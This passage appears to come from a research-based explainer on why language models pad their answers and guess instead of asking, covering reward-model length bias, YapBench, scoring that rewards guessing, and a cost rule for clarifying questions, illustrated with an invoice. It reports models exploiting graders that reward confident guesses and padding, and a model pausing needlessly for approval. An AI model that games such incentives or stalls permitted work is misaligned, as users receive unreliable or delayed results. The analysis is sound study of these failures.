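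Some of the preference for length may be reasonable. Hu and colleagues argued in 2024 that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. That would be a good reason to prefer a longer travel plan, but not the padded invoice, because all of the invoice's extra information is about something the consultant didn't ask about.

### Newer reward models can punish length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured length bias in recent reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They used school mathematics questions because a correct answer to these can be short or long. For each question they generated a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is concise or wordy.

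None of the five reward models they tested met this standard. The oldest, built on the DeBERTa model, usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy but did no better than chance when it was concise, so it was evidently responding to length. Several newer reward models sometimes made the opposite mistake, scoring a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create a bias toward short ones.

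So the 2023 findings no longer describe every reward model. They may still describe how some products are trained, because Fein and colleagues tested openly available reward models, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their own. Fein and colleagues also acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, which has no answer key.

Surface features other than length can also raise a response's reward. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* also measures biases linked to paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type. A cheerful opening and a bulleted list in bold could therefore raise the reward for the padded invoice even if its length had no effect.

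### What happens when developers correct for length

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, lists three ways to correct a reward model:

- divide the reward by the length of the answer;
- include length as an input in training and teach the reward model to disregard it;
- estimate the effect of length by regression afterwards and subtract it.

The crudest of these corrections divides the reward by the word count. The plain invoice gets 2.2 / 100, or 0.022 per word, and the padded one gets about 0.006, so the right answer scores higher. But a literal misreading that says only "Invoice" and "Acme 3 days consulting 800/day" has just six words. Even if its reward is only 0.2, it scores 0.033 per word, more than the plain invoice.

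Regression works perfectly in the invented example because subtracting 0.2 per 100 words leaves the original quality scores of 2.0 and 1.7. In practice, developers have to estimate the effect of length from real answers, some of which are longer because they are better. If the estimate attributes part of that quality to length, the corrected reward will penalise answers that need to be long, such as an invoice with every legal detail.

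A safer correction is possible when a program can check the answer. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) gives correct answers a higher reward when they are shorter than the average correct answer to the same problem. Wrong answers get no extra reward for being short. On easier problems, this made responses much shorter with little loss of performance. The same method could be used for the arithmetic on an invoice, but not for the message in Priya's leaving card, because a program couldn't check it.

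Fein and colleagues corrected the reward model by changing its internal representation of an answer, which is a long list of numbers. They averaged these numbers over the wordy correct answers and over the concise ones, took the difference, and removed that component before the model calculated its reward. On a separate set of varied prompts, the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model fell from 0.611 to 0.067 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Accuracy on that set, averaged over the five reward models, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

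Lamparth and colleagues examined what a length correction does to the language model that developers then train. They took a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained it with one of the newer reward models and a penalty for every token:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value. Raising it from 0 to 8 had these effects:

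| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of reply | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The replies got about a sixth shorter. The model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. The runs without a penalty kept their original confidence and trivia accuracy, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the change.

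A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words. Fein and colleagues had found that reward models already penalise expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. A length penalty adds a second reason to leave doubt out. On the invoice, "I have assumed tax at 20 per cent" is the most useful sentence outside the document, but a general pressure towards brevity could remove it along with the advice about late fees.

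The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so larger systems may behave differently. But the problem would be easy to miss, because none of the 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough to show it had removed a bias instead of moving it to another feature. Thirteen did not measure whether the trained model's answers had improved. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, including Fein and colleagues' method, which lowered quality with one of five reward models. The two papers share several researchers, which makes the criticism more credible but leaves it without independent confirmation.

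One of the re-tests shows how a correction for length can look more successful than it is. An earlier method adjusted rewards for length across a large pool of answers, which cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the pool mixed prompts that need long answers with prompts that need short ones, whereas in training or selection a reward model compares answers to the same prompt. When the re-test compared answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models penalised length on general prompts after the correction. For three of them, this penalty was larger than their original bias for or against length.

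### Do models write more when they are unsure?

People who don't know an answer often talk around it. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) argues that language models do something similar, which it calls verbosity compensation. This means giving a response that could be shorter without losing information, even though the prompt asked for a concise one.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on five sets of questions, mostly about long documents. Every correct answer had at most three words. The prompt told the model to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if it could. They counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. On average, 74.19 per cent of Mistral-7B's responses were verbose, compared with 50.40 per cent for GPT-4 and 13.62 per cent for Llama-3-70B, the least verbose model.

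The extra words took several forms. One model replied "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset, though the answer was 3,029. Another listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, apparently to cover several possible answers. Others repeated the question or added detail and formatting.

Verbose responses were also less accurate, by 27.61 per cent on questions about research papers. The true gap may be larger, because Zhang and colleagues scored each response by how much of the correct answer it contained, which gives longer responses more chances to score. Verbose responses showed more signs of uncertainty on all five sets. The researchers measured uncertainty in open models by the probability each model assigned to its own words, and in closed models by how much the answers varied when a question was repeated.

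This is good evidence that wordiness and uncertainty go together, but weaker evidence that uncertainty causes the wordiness, because the comparison is between responses to different questions. A hard question might make a model both less certain and more inclined to explain. A cut-off of three tokens also includes answers with very little surplus text. "It is very large" is a bad answer, but it is much shorter than six bullet points about late fees.

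An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by testing a model before and after preference training on two forms of the consultant's request. One form would include the tax status and other missing facts, and the other would omit them. The researchers would count only the words beyond the invoice or the necessary question. If preference training causes the padding, the padding should increase after that training even when the request is complete. If uncertainty causes it, supplying the facts should reduce it, even before preference training.

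The existing evidence covers only parts of this design. Singhal and colleagues tried a reward based only on length, and their results show that training can lengthen answers without changing what the model knows. Models also pad answers when they are very unlikely to be uncertain, so uncertainty is a poor explanation for that padding. When Borisov and colleagues asked for the largest planet in the solar system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all added facts about Jupiter's size to the one-word answer.

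Uncertainty and training rewards could both lengthen the same answer. A model that doesn't know the consultant's tax status might write a general paragraph about tax, then add a summary because training rewarded summaries. Reward models that penalise admitting uncertainty could also encourage the vague paragraph by scoring it higher than "I don't know", though none of these studies tested that directly.

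### YapBench measures the excess

Borisov and colleagues, who work at the company tabularis.ai, built a benchmark called YapBench to measure how much longer answers are than they need to be. They published it in January 2026. It has 304 English prompts in three categories, each chosen because a short answer is enough:

- Category A has 60 minimal or ambiguous inputs, such as "fix this", "42" or a row of dots, where the model should briefly ask what the user wants or acknowledge the message.
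- Category B has 126 factual questions with short answers, such as "Who wrote 1984?"
- Category C has 118 coding requests that need one line, such as a command to count the lines in a file.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, which they cut until losing anything more would make it wrong or unclear. For the question about *1984*, it is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The score for one response is its length in characters, *L*, beyond the length of that baseline, *B*:

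YapScore = max(0, *L* − *B*)

"George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25 characters, so its YapScore is 12. A response shorter than the baseline scores 0. The YapIndex for a model is the average of its median scores in the three categories:

YapIndex = (median A + median B + median C) / 3

The third measure, YapTax, converts the excess into money. It multiplies the tokens beyond the baseline by the provider's price per output token:

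YapTax = max(0, *T* − *T_B*) × price per token

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the response and *T_B* is the number in the baseline. Borisov and colleagues report the average cost per 1,000 prompts.

They tested 76 models, counting some models twice because they ran them with and without a reasoning mode. Each prompt went to the model alone, without a system prompt or any earlier conversation. They set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it and left Markdown symbols out of the character counts. This is a selection of the results, in characters:

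| Model | YapIndex | A: minimal input | B: facts | C: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
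| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

A model's YapIndex is only weakly related to its release date. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, has the lowest index, but across the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation was only 0.21, so date accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. With so few models, a correlation that small could easily be chance. The differences between models of the same period are much larger, which suggests that developers' training choices matter more than a general trend.

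A model's excess in each category matters more to a business than its overall rank. GPT-5 had the lowest excess of any model on factual questions but added 272.5 characters to minimal inputs. GPT-4o had little excess on minimal inputs but a lot on code. GPT-5.2, a leading model of late 2025, had a median excess of 190 characters on minimal inputs, which is roughly 30 words, or about two unwanted sentences.

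Some individual responses were much worse. Gemini 3 Flash replied to "42" with sections on Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. When DeepSeek V3.2 received only "1", its reasoning text mentioned asking what the user meant, but continued, "I'll assume the user wants information about the number 1." The model then wrote a short lecture on the number and put its question at the end. Reasoning text may not reveal the real cause of an answer, but this example fits Borisov and colleagues' view that models have learned to give substantial answers even when the prompt contains nothing to answer.

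Reasoning modes had no consistent effect on the visible answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same with and without them. With reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2's index fell from 426.2 to 215, while Qwen-Plus's rose from 267.3 to 800.3.

### A YapScore for the invoice

The consultant's request doesn't belong to any of the three categories, but the formula still applies once someone has chosen a baseline. If the software has every detail missing from the request on file, the minimal sufficient answer is the invoice, assumed here to be 420 characters long. If the software lacks only the currency and the tax status, the answer could be "Which currency, and do you charge VAT?", which is 38 characters long. The lengths of the three longest answers below are invented.

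| Answer | Length | YapScore if details are missing | YapScore if details are on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question about currency and VAT | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| "Invoice" and, below it, "Acme 3 days consulting 800/day" | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Invoice with an unsupported or wrong tax rate | 420 | 382 | 0 |
| Invoice with advice around it | 1,400 | 1,362 | 980 |
| Essay on invoicing | 5,400 | 5,362 | 4,980 |

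The useless page gets a perfect score of 0 in both cases. An invoice with the wrong tax rate also scores 0 when the correct invoice is the baseline, as does an unnecessary question when the software does have her details. YapBench measures padding, so a business that chose a model by its YapScore alone could easily end up with more literal misreadings.

Borisov and colleagues left out a check for correctness because they thought nearly any model would get the factual and coding prompts right. One of their examples casts doubt on this. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered Mercury, but its padding introduced an error as well as wasting the reader's time. It added that Pluto is larger than Mercury in diameter, even though the same reply gave Mercury's diameter as 4,879 kilometres and Pluto's as 2,377.

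The baselines also depend on judgement. The researchers wrote them, settled disagreements through internal review, and accept that some subjectivity remains. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, they use "0°C" as the baseline for one wording of the question and "0" for another. A difference of a few characters hardly matters for GLM-4.5, but it matters more near the top of the table, where giving a complete sentence instead of a bare name can account for much of a model's excess on factual questions.

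A median can also hide rare but very long replies. In the last section's invented example, 15 answers in 100 were articles about invoicing. If the other 85 had no padding, the median YapScore would be 0, even though about one user in seven would have received an article. Borisov and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend reporting percentiles as well.

*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) reports the share of responses that reach 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, a measure that would catch those essays. Its prompts ask for enormous outputs, such as 1,250 riddles, so we can learn little about short requests from its results. But a developer could apply the same measure to invoices with a much lower limit, such as 300 tokens.

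### What padding costs

In YapBench, the YapTax, or cost of padding, was highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 had a low YapIndex but still ranked among the ten most expensive models, at $1.39, because its price per token was high. YapTax is a mean over all prompts rather than a median, so very long replies count towards it. It leaves out reasoning tokens where the provider reports them separately, although customers often pay for those too.

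For most businesses, the reader's time will cost more than the extra tokens. The padded invoice has 980 surplus characters. Assuming four characters to a token and a price of $10 per million output tokens, the surplus is 245 tokens and costs about a quarter of a cent, or $2.45 for 1,000 invoices. At six characters to a word, counting the space, it is also about 163 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 41 seconds to read them, or more than 11 hours for 1,000 invoices. Most people would skim, but skimming would have to take almost no time before the tokens cost more.

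### Longer defaults in Claude Opus 5

The published YapBench table covers models available by the end of 2025, and Borisov and colleagues maintain an online leaderboard for later ones. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, a developer guide to one newer model, states that the model's default responses to users are longer than those of earlier Opus models, and that the files it writes, such as reports and summaries, are often longer too.

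Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product, so the direction of the change is credible. But the guide gives no figures, and a comparison with Opus 4.5's YapIndex of 97 would require running the same prompts on the new model. The guide also doesn't give a cause, which could be preference training, a deliberate choice to suit the long technical tasks Anthropic built the model for, or both.

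According to Anthropic's guide, Opus 5's effort setting controls how much the model thinks, and lowering it doesn't reliably shorten what the user sees, such as the invoice message. A brief instruction to be concise works better.

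## Why do models guess, and when should they ask?

If the accounting software doesn't hold the consultant's tax status, the best reply to her request is a short question about currency and VAT. Models often write the invoice anyway, and both their training and their testing make this likely. Raters in preference training usually compare single replies, so a question looks unfinished beside a full answer. Many standard tests also give credit only for an answer.

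### Why a question loses to a guess

In ordinary preference training, a rater reads the conversation and ranks several next replies. Suppose a consultant has asked for an invoice, and one reply is a finished invoice with tax at 20 per cent and the other is "Which currency, and do you charge VAT?" The rater doesn't know the consultant's tax status and never sees the invoice that would follow her answer, so the first reply looks complete and the second looks as if the assistant has done no work.

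In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this is why models tend to pick one meaning of an ambiguous question and answer it. They called this speculation, and they had no access to the training of commercial models. They did test a remedy, rating a clarifying question by the answer the model gives after the user replies.

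The researchers simulated users, starting from short factual questions that people had typed into Google. Many of these questions have several correct answers, depending on what the person meant, so the researchers treated each correct answer as the one a different user wanted. The model asked a clarifying question, the simulated users replied, and the model then answered each of them. The clarifying question scored well if those final answers matched what the users wanted. If a direct answer did equally well, the direct answer was preferred, which discourages needless questions.

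The results below are F1 scores for three small open models. F1 measures how well the model's answers match the ones the users wanted, and 100 is perfect. The models in the last two columns always asked a question first.

| Model | Answers directly | Asks, trained on ratings of single replies | Asks, trained on what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
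| Gemma | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Rating the later answer therefore added between 4 and 6 points, because the models learned to ask more useful questions. Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer agreed with human judgements of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7 per cent of cases, compared with 52.1 per cent for random choice. The simulated users were also unusually helpful, since GPT-4 played them and had access to the answer each one wanted.

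Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that many benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer, an "I don't know" or a request for clarification. If the model has a chance *q* of being right, a guess earns *q* points on average and a question earns 0, so guessing is the better choice whenever *q* is above 0. Of ten widely used benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained made-up facts.

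A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that says when it is unsure, and a developer who chooses between versions by these scores will release the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their argument is mainly about facts that a model might have learned. The consultant's tax status is a harder case because it was never in the training data, and standard tests contain few cases like it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* notes that researchers have mostly evaluated models on single, complete instructions. A clarifying question is nearly always a mistake on such tests.

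### Early guesses persist

A wrong guess would do little harm if the model dropped it as soon as the user supplied the missing fact. *LLMs Get Lost* tests whether models do this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing them one at a time. In one maths problem, the user first asks only how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

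They did this with 600 instructions across six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user. They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, which made more than 200,000 conversations, and compared three conditions:

- the model received the original instruction in one message;
- it received all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list;
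- it received at most one piece per message.

Scores in the last condition were 39 per cent lower on average than with the original instruction. Scores with the bulleted list were 95 per cent of the original, so the new wording was not the main problem. Most of the drop came from reduced consistency. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

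In the code and maths tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. The paper's explanation is that an early answer contains assumptions which the model then fails to discard. The comparison doesn't prove this, because conversations with early answers may differ in other ways. But answers also grew longer over the course of a conversation, and even the correct programs were 27 per cent longer than correct programs written from the full instruction, as we would expect if they contained leftovers from earlier attempts.

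Suppose the assistant sends the consultant an invoice with 20 per cent tax, and she replies that she isn't registered for VAT. The assistant might delete the tax line but keep the total of 2,880, which includes the tax. If she then has to make two more corrections, it could fail to update a related detail each time.

Repeating everything the user had said so far at each turn helped only a little. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 90.9 for the bulleted list. This suggests that the accounting software would work better if it put the consultant's answers into a new prompt with her original request and left out the faulty draft.

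The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and real users don't usually ration information so strictly. Still, in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages made the results unreliable.

### Do models notice what is missing?

Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, studied models that answer by calling software tools, such as a weather service. They wrote 575 complete queries, then made 599 underspecified ones by removing details that the tools needed. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" They asked each model whether it had enough information, then let it attempt the task. In a second round, the model could also ask a person questions. They used a vote across five runs of GPT-4o to judge whether each final answer resolved the query.

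| Model | Noticed the gap | Success on complete queries | Success with details missing | Success when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 67% | 31% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 68% | 36% | 61% |
| Llama 405B | 11% | 53% | 25% | 53% |
| Qwen-72B | 8% | 54% | 40% | 48% |

Claude noticed missing information far more often than GPT-4o but succeeded less often when it couldn't ask for it. Many of GPT-4o's successes were lucky. In 33 per cent of underspecified queries, it wrongly said it had enough information and still passed. One query asked how "the stock" was doing without naming a company, and a model that assumed the S&P 500 index could pass, since people often mean that. Some of these passes may only show that the guess seemed reasonable to the grader, as a tax rate of 20 per cent would.

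Being able to ask questions made a large difference, even for models that rarely reported missing information. In the second round, GPT-4o reported missing information in 21 per cent of cases but asked a question in 58 per cent. Developers should therefore give the model an explicit way to ask the user questions, and shouldn't rely on its yes-or-no answer about whether it needs to ask.

These are old models. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues published tests of newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on logic puzzles with facts removed. The models said that nothing was missing in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Their main error was instead to underestimate how much was missing. When a puzzle lacked two facts, they gave too low a number more than four times as often as too high a one. These results aren't directly comparable with those from the older models, because the puzzles are artificial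 and the models chose from a list of possible numbers.

The models were also poor at working out which facts they needed. When two facts were missing, no model named exactly the right pair in more than 40 per cent of puzzles, and when three were missing, none passed 20 per cent. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only modestly. They solved the puzzles when given the missing facts, so their weakness was in asking rather than reasoning.

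In full conversations, where models could ask one question at a time, they often stopped asking too soon. A bad first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, these conversations ended with enough information nearly as often (within 5 percentage points) as those with a good first question. Continuing to ask mattered more when more facts were missing.

Huang and colleagues scored the models' questions separately from their final answers because a model can guess correctly even when its questions are bad. On an existing medical benchmark, one fairly small model got roughly 60 to 70 per cent of cases right from the incomplete opening description alone.

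With the invoice, the model would make the same kind of mistake if it asked about the currency, got an answer and then wrote the document with a made-up tax rate. The software can prevent much of this by keeping a list of the invoice's fields and checking which are still empty, so that the model doesn't have to judge when it has asked enough.

### When is a question worth its cost?

An assistant that asked about every empty field in the list would be tiresome. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model ask a question only if its value exceeds the burden on the user. They estimate that value as how much better the outcome would be, on average, if the model had the user's answer than if it acted now. They tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best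 hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings.

A simpler rule follows if the answer settles the matter completely. Let *p* be the chance that the model's best assumption is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong assumption, and *c* the cost of a question, all from the user's point of view. Going ahead costs *p* × *L* on average, and asking costs *c*. Asking is therefore better when:

*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *L*

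If a question takes one minute of the consultant's time and a wrong assumption wastes twenty, the assistant should ask whenever the chance that its assumption is wrong is above 1/20, or 5 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring system for tests that amounts to the same rule. The test has a stated confidence target *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above *t*. Here 1 − *t* corresponds to *c*/*L*. A threshold of 5 per cent means a target of 0.95 and a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer. Ordinary grading has no penalty for wrong answers, so *t* is 0, the threshold is 100 per cent, and a model that follows the incentives would never ask.

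The rule needs two adjustments in practice. First, users sometimes give wrong answers. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, includes this possibility in its mathematics. If the user's answer is wrong with probability *e* and the system follows it, the expected loss from asking is *c* + *e* × *L*, and the threshold rises to *c*/*L* + *e*. If the consultant gets her tax status wrong 2 per cent of the time, the threshold rises from 5 to 7 per cent.

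Second, a vague question takes up the user's time without settling anything. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models tend to ask safe, generic questions, which yield little information, unless their design rewards them for reducing uncertainty. The consultant may take longer to answer "Could you tell me more about the invoice?" than "Do you charge VAT?", and the answer might still not include the tax rate.

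### The invoice, field by field

The chance of an error and the time it wastes differ from field to field, so the assistant should apply the rule to each field separately. The threshold and the expected time lost are calculated from the other figures here, which are invented. A question takes one minute. The 20 per cent chance of error for tax comes from the earlier assumption that one user in five is not registered.

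| Field | Best assumption | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Threshold | Expected cost of assuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 20 per cent | 20% | 20 min | 5% | 4.0 min |
| Day rate | 800 before tax | 10% | 20 min | 5% | 2.0 min |
| Currency | Pounds | 4% | 20 min | 5% | 0.8 min |
| Due date | In 30 days | 5% | 4 min | 25% | 0.2 min |
| Date of issue | Today | 2% | 5 min | 20% | 0.1 min |

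The assistant should ask about tax and the day rate and assume the rest. A wrong tax rate is harder to fix than a wrong due date, because the consultant has to cancel the invoice, send another and explain the mistake to Acme. She can correct a due date with a short email.

The order of the questions also matters. If she isn't registered for VAT, 800 is the price, and there is no need to ask whether it includes tax. Huang and colleagues found a similar dependence in tasks based on medical guidelines, where an early finding determines which test is relevant next. Models that asked in the wrong order reached fewer correct conclusions, even when they eventually collected every fact.

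The table omits the invoice number and Acme's address because the assistant would almost certainly guess them wrong. Under the rule, asking is better than guessing. But the assistant should always check first whether the software has them on file, since that requires no effort from the consultant.

A question takes less time if the assistant is already asking another one. The chance of getting the currency wrong is just below the threshold for a separate interruption. But if the assistant is already asking about tax, adding "and is this in pounds?" to the same message might take only 15 seconds more. The threshold for the currency then falls to 0.25/20, or 1.25 per cent, well below the 4 per cent chance of error. The due date still isn't worth asking about, because its threshold falls only to 6.25 per cent.

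Saving the answers reduces the time spent per invoice much further. The consultant's tax status rarely changes. If the software asks once and uses the answer on 50 invoices, the question takes 1.2 seconds per invoice and the threshold is 0.1 per cent. It would make sense to ask about nearly all such facts when she first sets up her account.

### Asking first or showing a draft

The assistant could also write the invoice straight away and show the consultant what it doesn't know, either by filling in a field and marking it as an assumption or by leaving the field blank. Both let her see most of her invoice at once, but if a field is filled in, she may overlook the mark.

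Suppose it takes *d* minutes to read a marked assumption, *r* minutes to correct a wrong one, and that she misses the mark with probability *m*. The expected cost of a marked assumption is then:

*d* + *p* × [(1 − *m*) × *r* + *m* × *L*]

The next table sets *d* to 0.2 minutes, *r* to 0.5 and *m* to 10 per cent. It assumes that filling in a blank always takes half a minute, that the software blocks any invoice with a blank in it, and that an unmarked assumption goes through unnoticed.

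| What the assistant does | Tax rate | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes without saying so | 4.0 min | 0.8 min |
| Asks before writing | 1.0 min | 1.0 min |
| Marks the assumption in a draft | 0.69 min | 0.30 min |
| Leaves a blank in a draft | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |

With these figures, the assistant should leave the tax rate blank, because she would often have to correct a guess anyway. It should fill in the currency and mark it as a guess, because that guess is nearly always right and she only needs to glance at it.

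The result for marked assumptions depends heavily on whether she reads the marks. If she misses more than about 18 per cent of those on the tax line, asking first becomes the better choice. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people checked AI recommendations against a written list of requirements. Only six found the recommendation that broke a requirement, and only one found the factual error in another. Nobody had marked those errors, and a visible mark would surely help, but it should be next to the tax figure, not in a sentence below the invoice.

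OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, also recommends showing the work first. One suggested prompt tells the model to finish everything it already has permission to do before asking a question, so that the user approves a concrete result. Another tells it not to add unsolicited warnings or disclaimers about hypothetical risks. A developer who copies both should make an exception for assumptions, because the model might otherwise treat "VAT assumed at 20 per cent" as a disclaimer and leave it out.

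Drafts suit an underspecified request better than an ambiguous one. The consultant can correct a tax rate in seconds, but if she wanted a guide to invoicing, a draft invoice is useless and the model has to start again. Drafts also bring back the problem of early guesses persisting. The software can avoid this by storing her correction as a field and regenerating the invoice from the stored fields, instead of asking the model to edit its draft.

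### When the model misjudges its own chances

The rule works only if *p* is roughly right. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, if it gives each of 100 assumptions a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, about 5 of them should be wrong. If the model puts the chance of a wrong tax rate at 3 per cent when it is actually 20 per cent, it will go ahead without asking, and the consultant will lose an average of 4 minutes per invoice instead of 1.

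The opposite error wastes less time. If the model estimates a 20 per cent chance of a wrong currency when the true chance is 4 per cent, it asks a question that takes 1 minute to avoid an expected loss of 0.8 minutes, which wastes 0.2 minutes. A needless question wastes at most 1 minute, whereas failing to ask a necessary one can waste 20. If nobody knows how good the model's estimates are, it is safer to ask about fields where a wrong guess would waste a lot of time, regardless of the model's confidence.

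Models may be overconfident for several reasons. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which draws on earlier studies, reports that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. A length penalty may also increase overconfidence, as it did in the experiment where a small model became more confident and less accurate.

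Dong and colleagues' method replaces a hand-tuned confidence threshold with a calculation, but the difficulty remains because the probabilities in the calculation still come from asking the model. Running the request several times and checking whether the answers agree is also unreliable, because models often misread the request the same way every time.

For a common field, the business can use its own records instead. If 20 per cent of its customers are not registered for VAT, then *p* for the tax line is 0.2, regardless of the model's stated confidence. For other fields, it can log the model's stated confidence and count how often the assumption was wrong. Checking a low threshold takes many cases. By the earlier formula for spotting rare violations, the business needs 59 correct cases in a row to rule out an error rate of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

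### Too many questions

A model can also ask too many questions. If the assistant asked seven separate questions and each took a minute, the consultant could probably have typed the invoice herself in less time.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption. OpenAI designed it to ask when more input could materially change the result, but acknowledges that it may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. It also tends to ask questions as it works, without stopping for the answers. Unclear or conflicting instructions in the files it reads can make it pause early.

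The guide gives no figures for how much more often Astra asks or how many of the extra questions are useful. But it does list unnecessary pauses for approval among the problems developers may have when they switch to GPT-6. Astra's behaviour is some evidence that developers can train a model to guess less and ask more.

By contrast, one of OpenAI's suggested prompts tells the model to infer what the user wants from the context and to lean towards action. Another tells it to treat openings such as "can you" and "help me" as instructions to do the work, instead of replying with a plan or an offer to continue.

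A general instruction to lean towards action raises the threshold for asking about every field at once. It would stop the assistant asking about the due date, but it might stop it asking about tax too. OpenAI advises developers using the earlier GPT-5.6 to specify when an important ambiguity should lead to a question. For the invoice, the instruction could be: "If the tax status is not on file, ask for it, and include the currency in the same message. Use today's date and 30-day terms, and mark both as assumptions. Ask nothing else." A developer can write this directly from the table of fields.

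There seems to be little direct evidence on how many questions people will tolerate, and the number probably depends on the task. Someone who welcomes ten questions when planning a wedding may resent two when sending a routine invoice. Quality matters too. In earlier research on web search that Zheng and colleagues review, good clarifying questions helped people find what they wanted and poor ones hindered them.

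For their own experiment, they recruited 180 people and gave each of them three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw a recommendation, and the other half saw one immediately. Each recommendation was supposed to meet three stated requirements, but two of the three that each person saw broke one of them.

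People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, so two questions were evidently not too many. But they spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes, and more often accepted a recommendation that broke a requirement, especially when the error concerned a part of the decision that a question had covered. In the apartment task, for example, an assistant might ask about someone's viewing preferences, follow the answer, and still propose a time when that person couldn't go.

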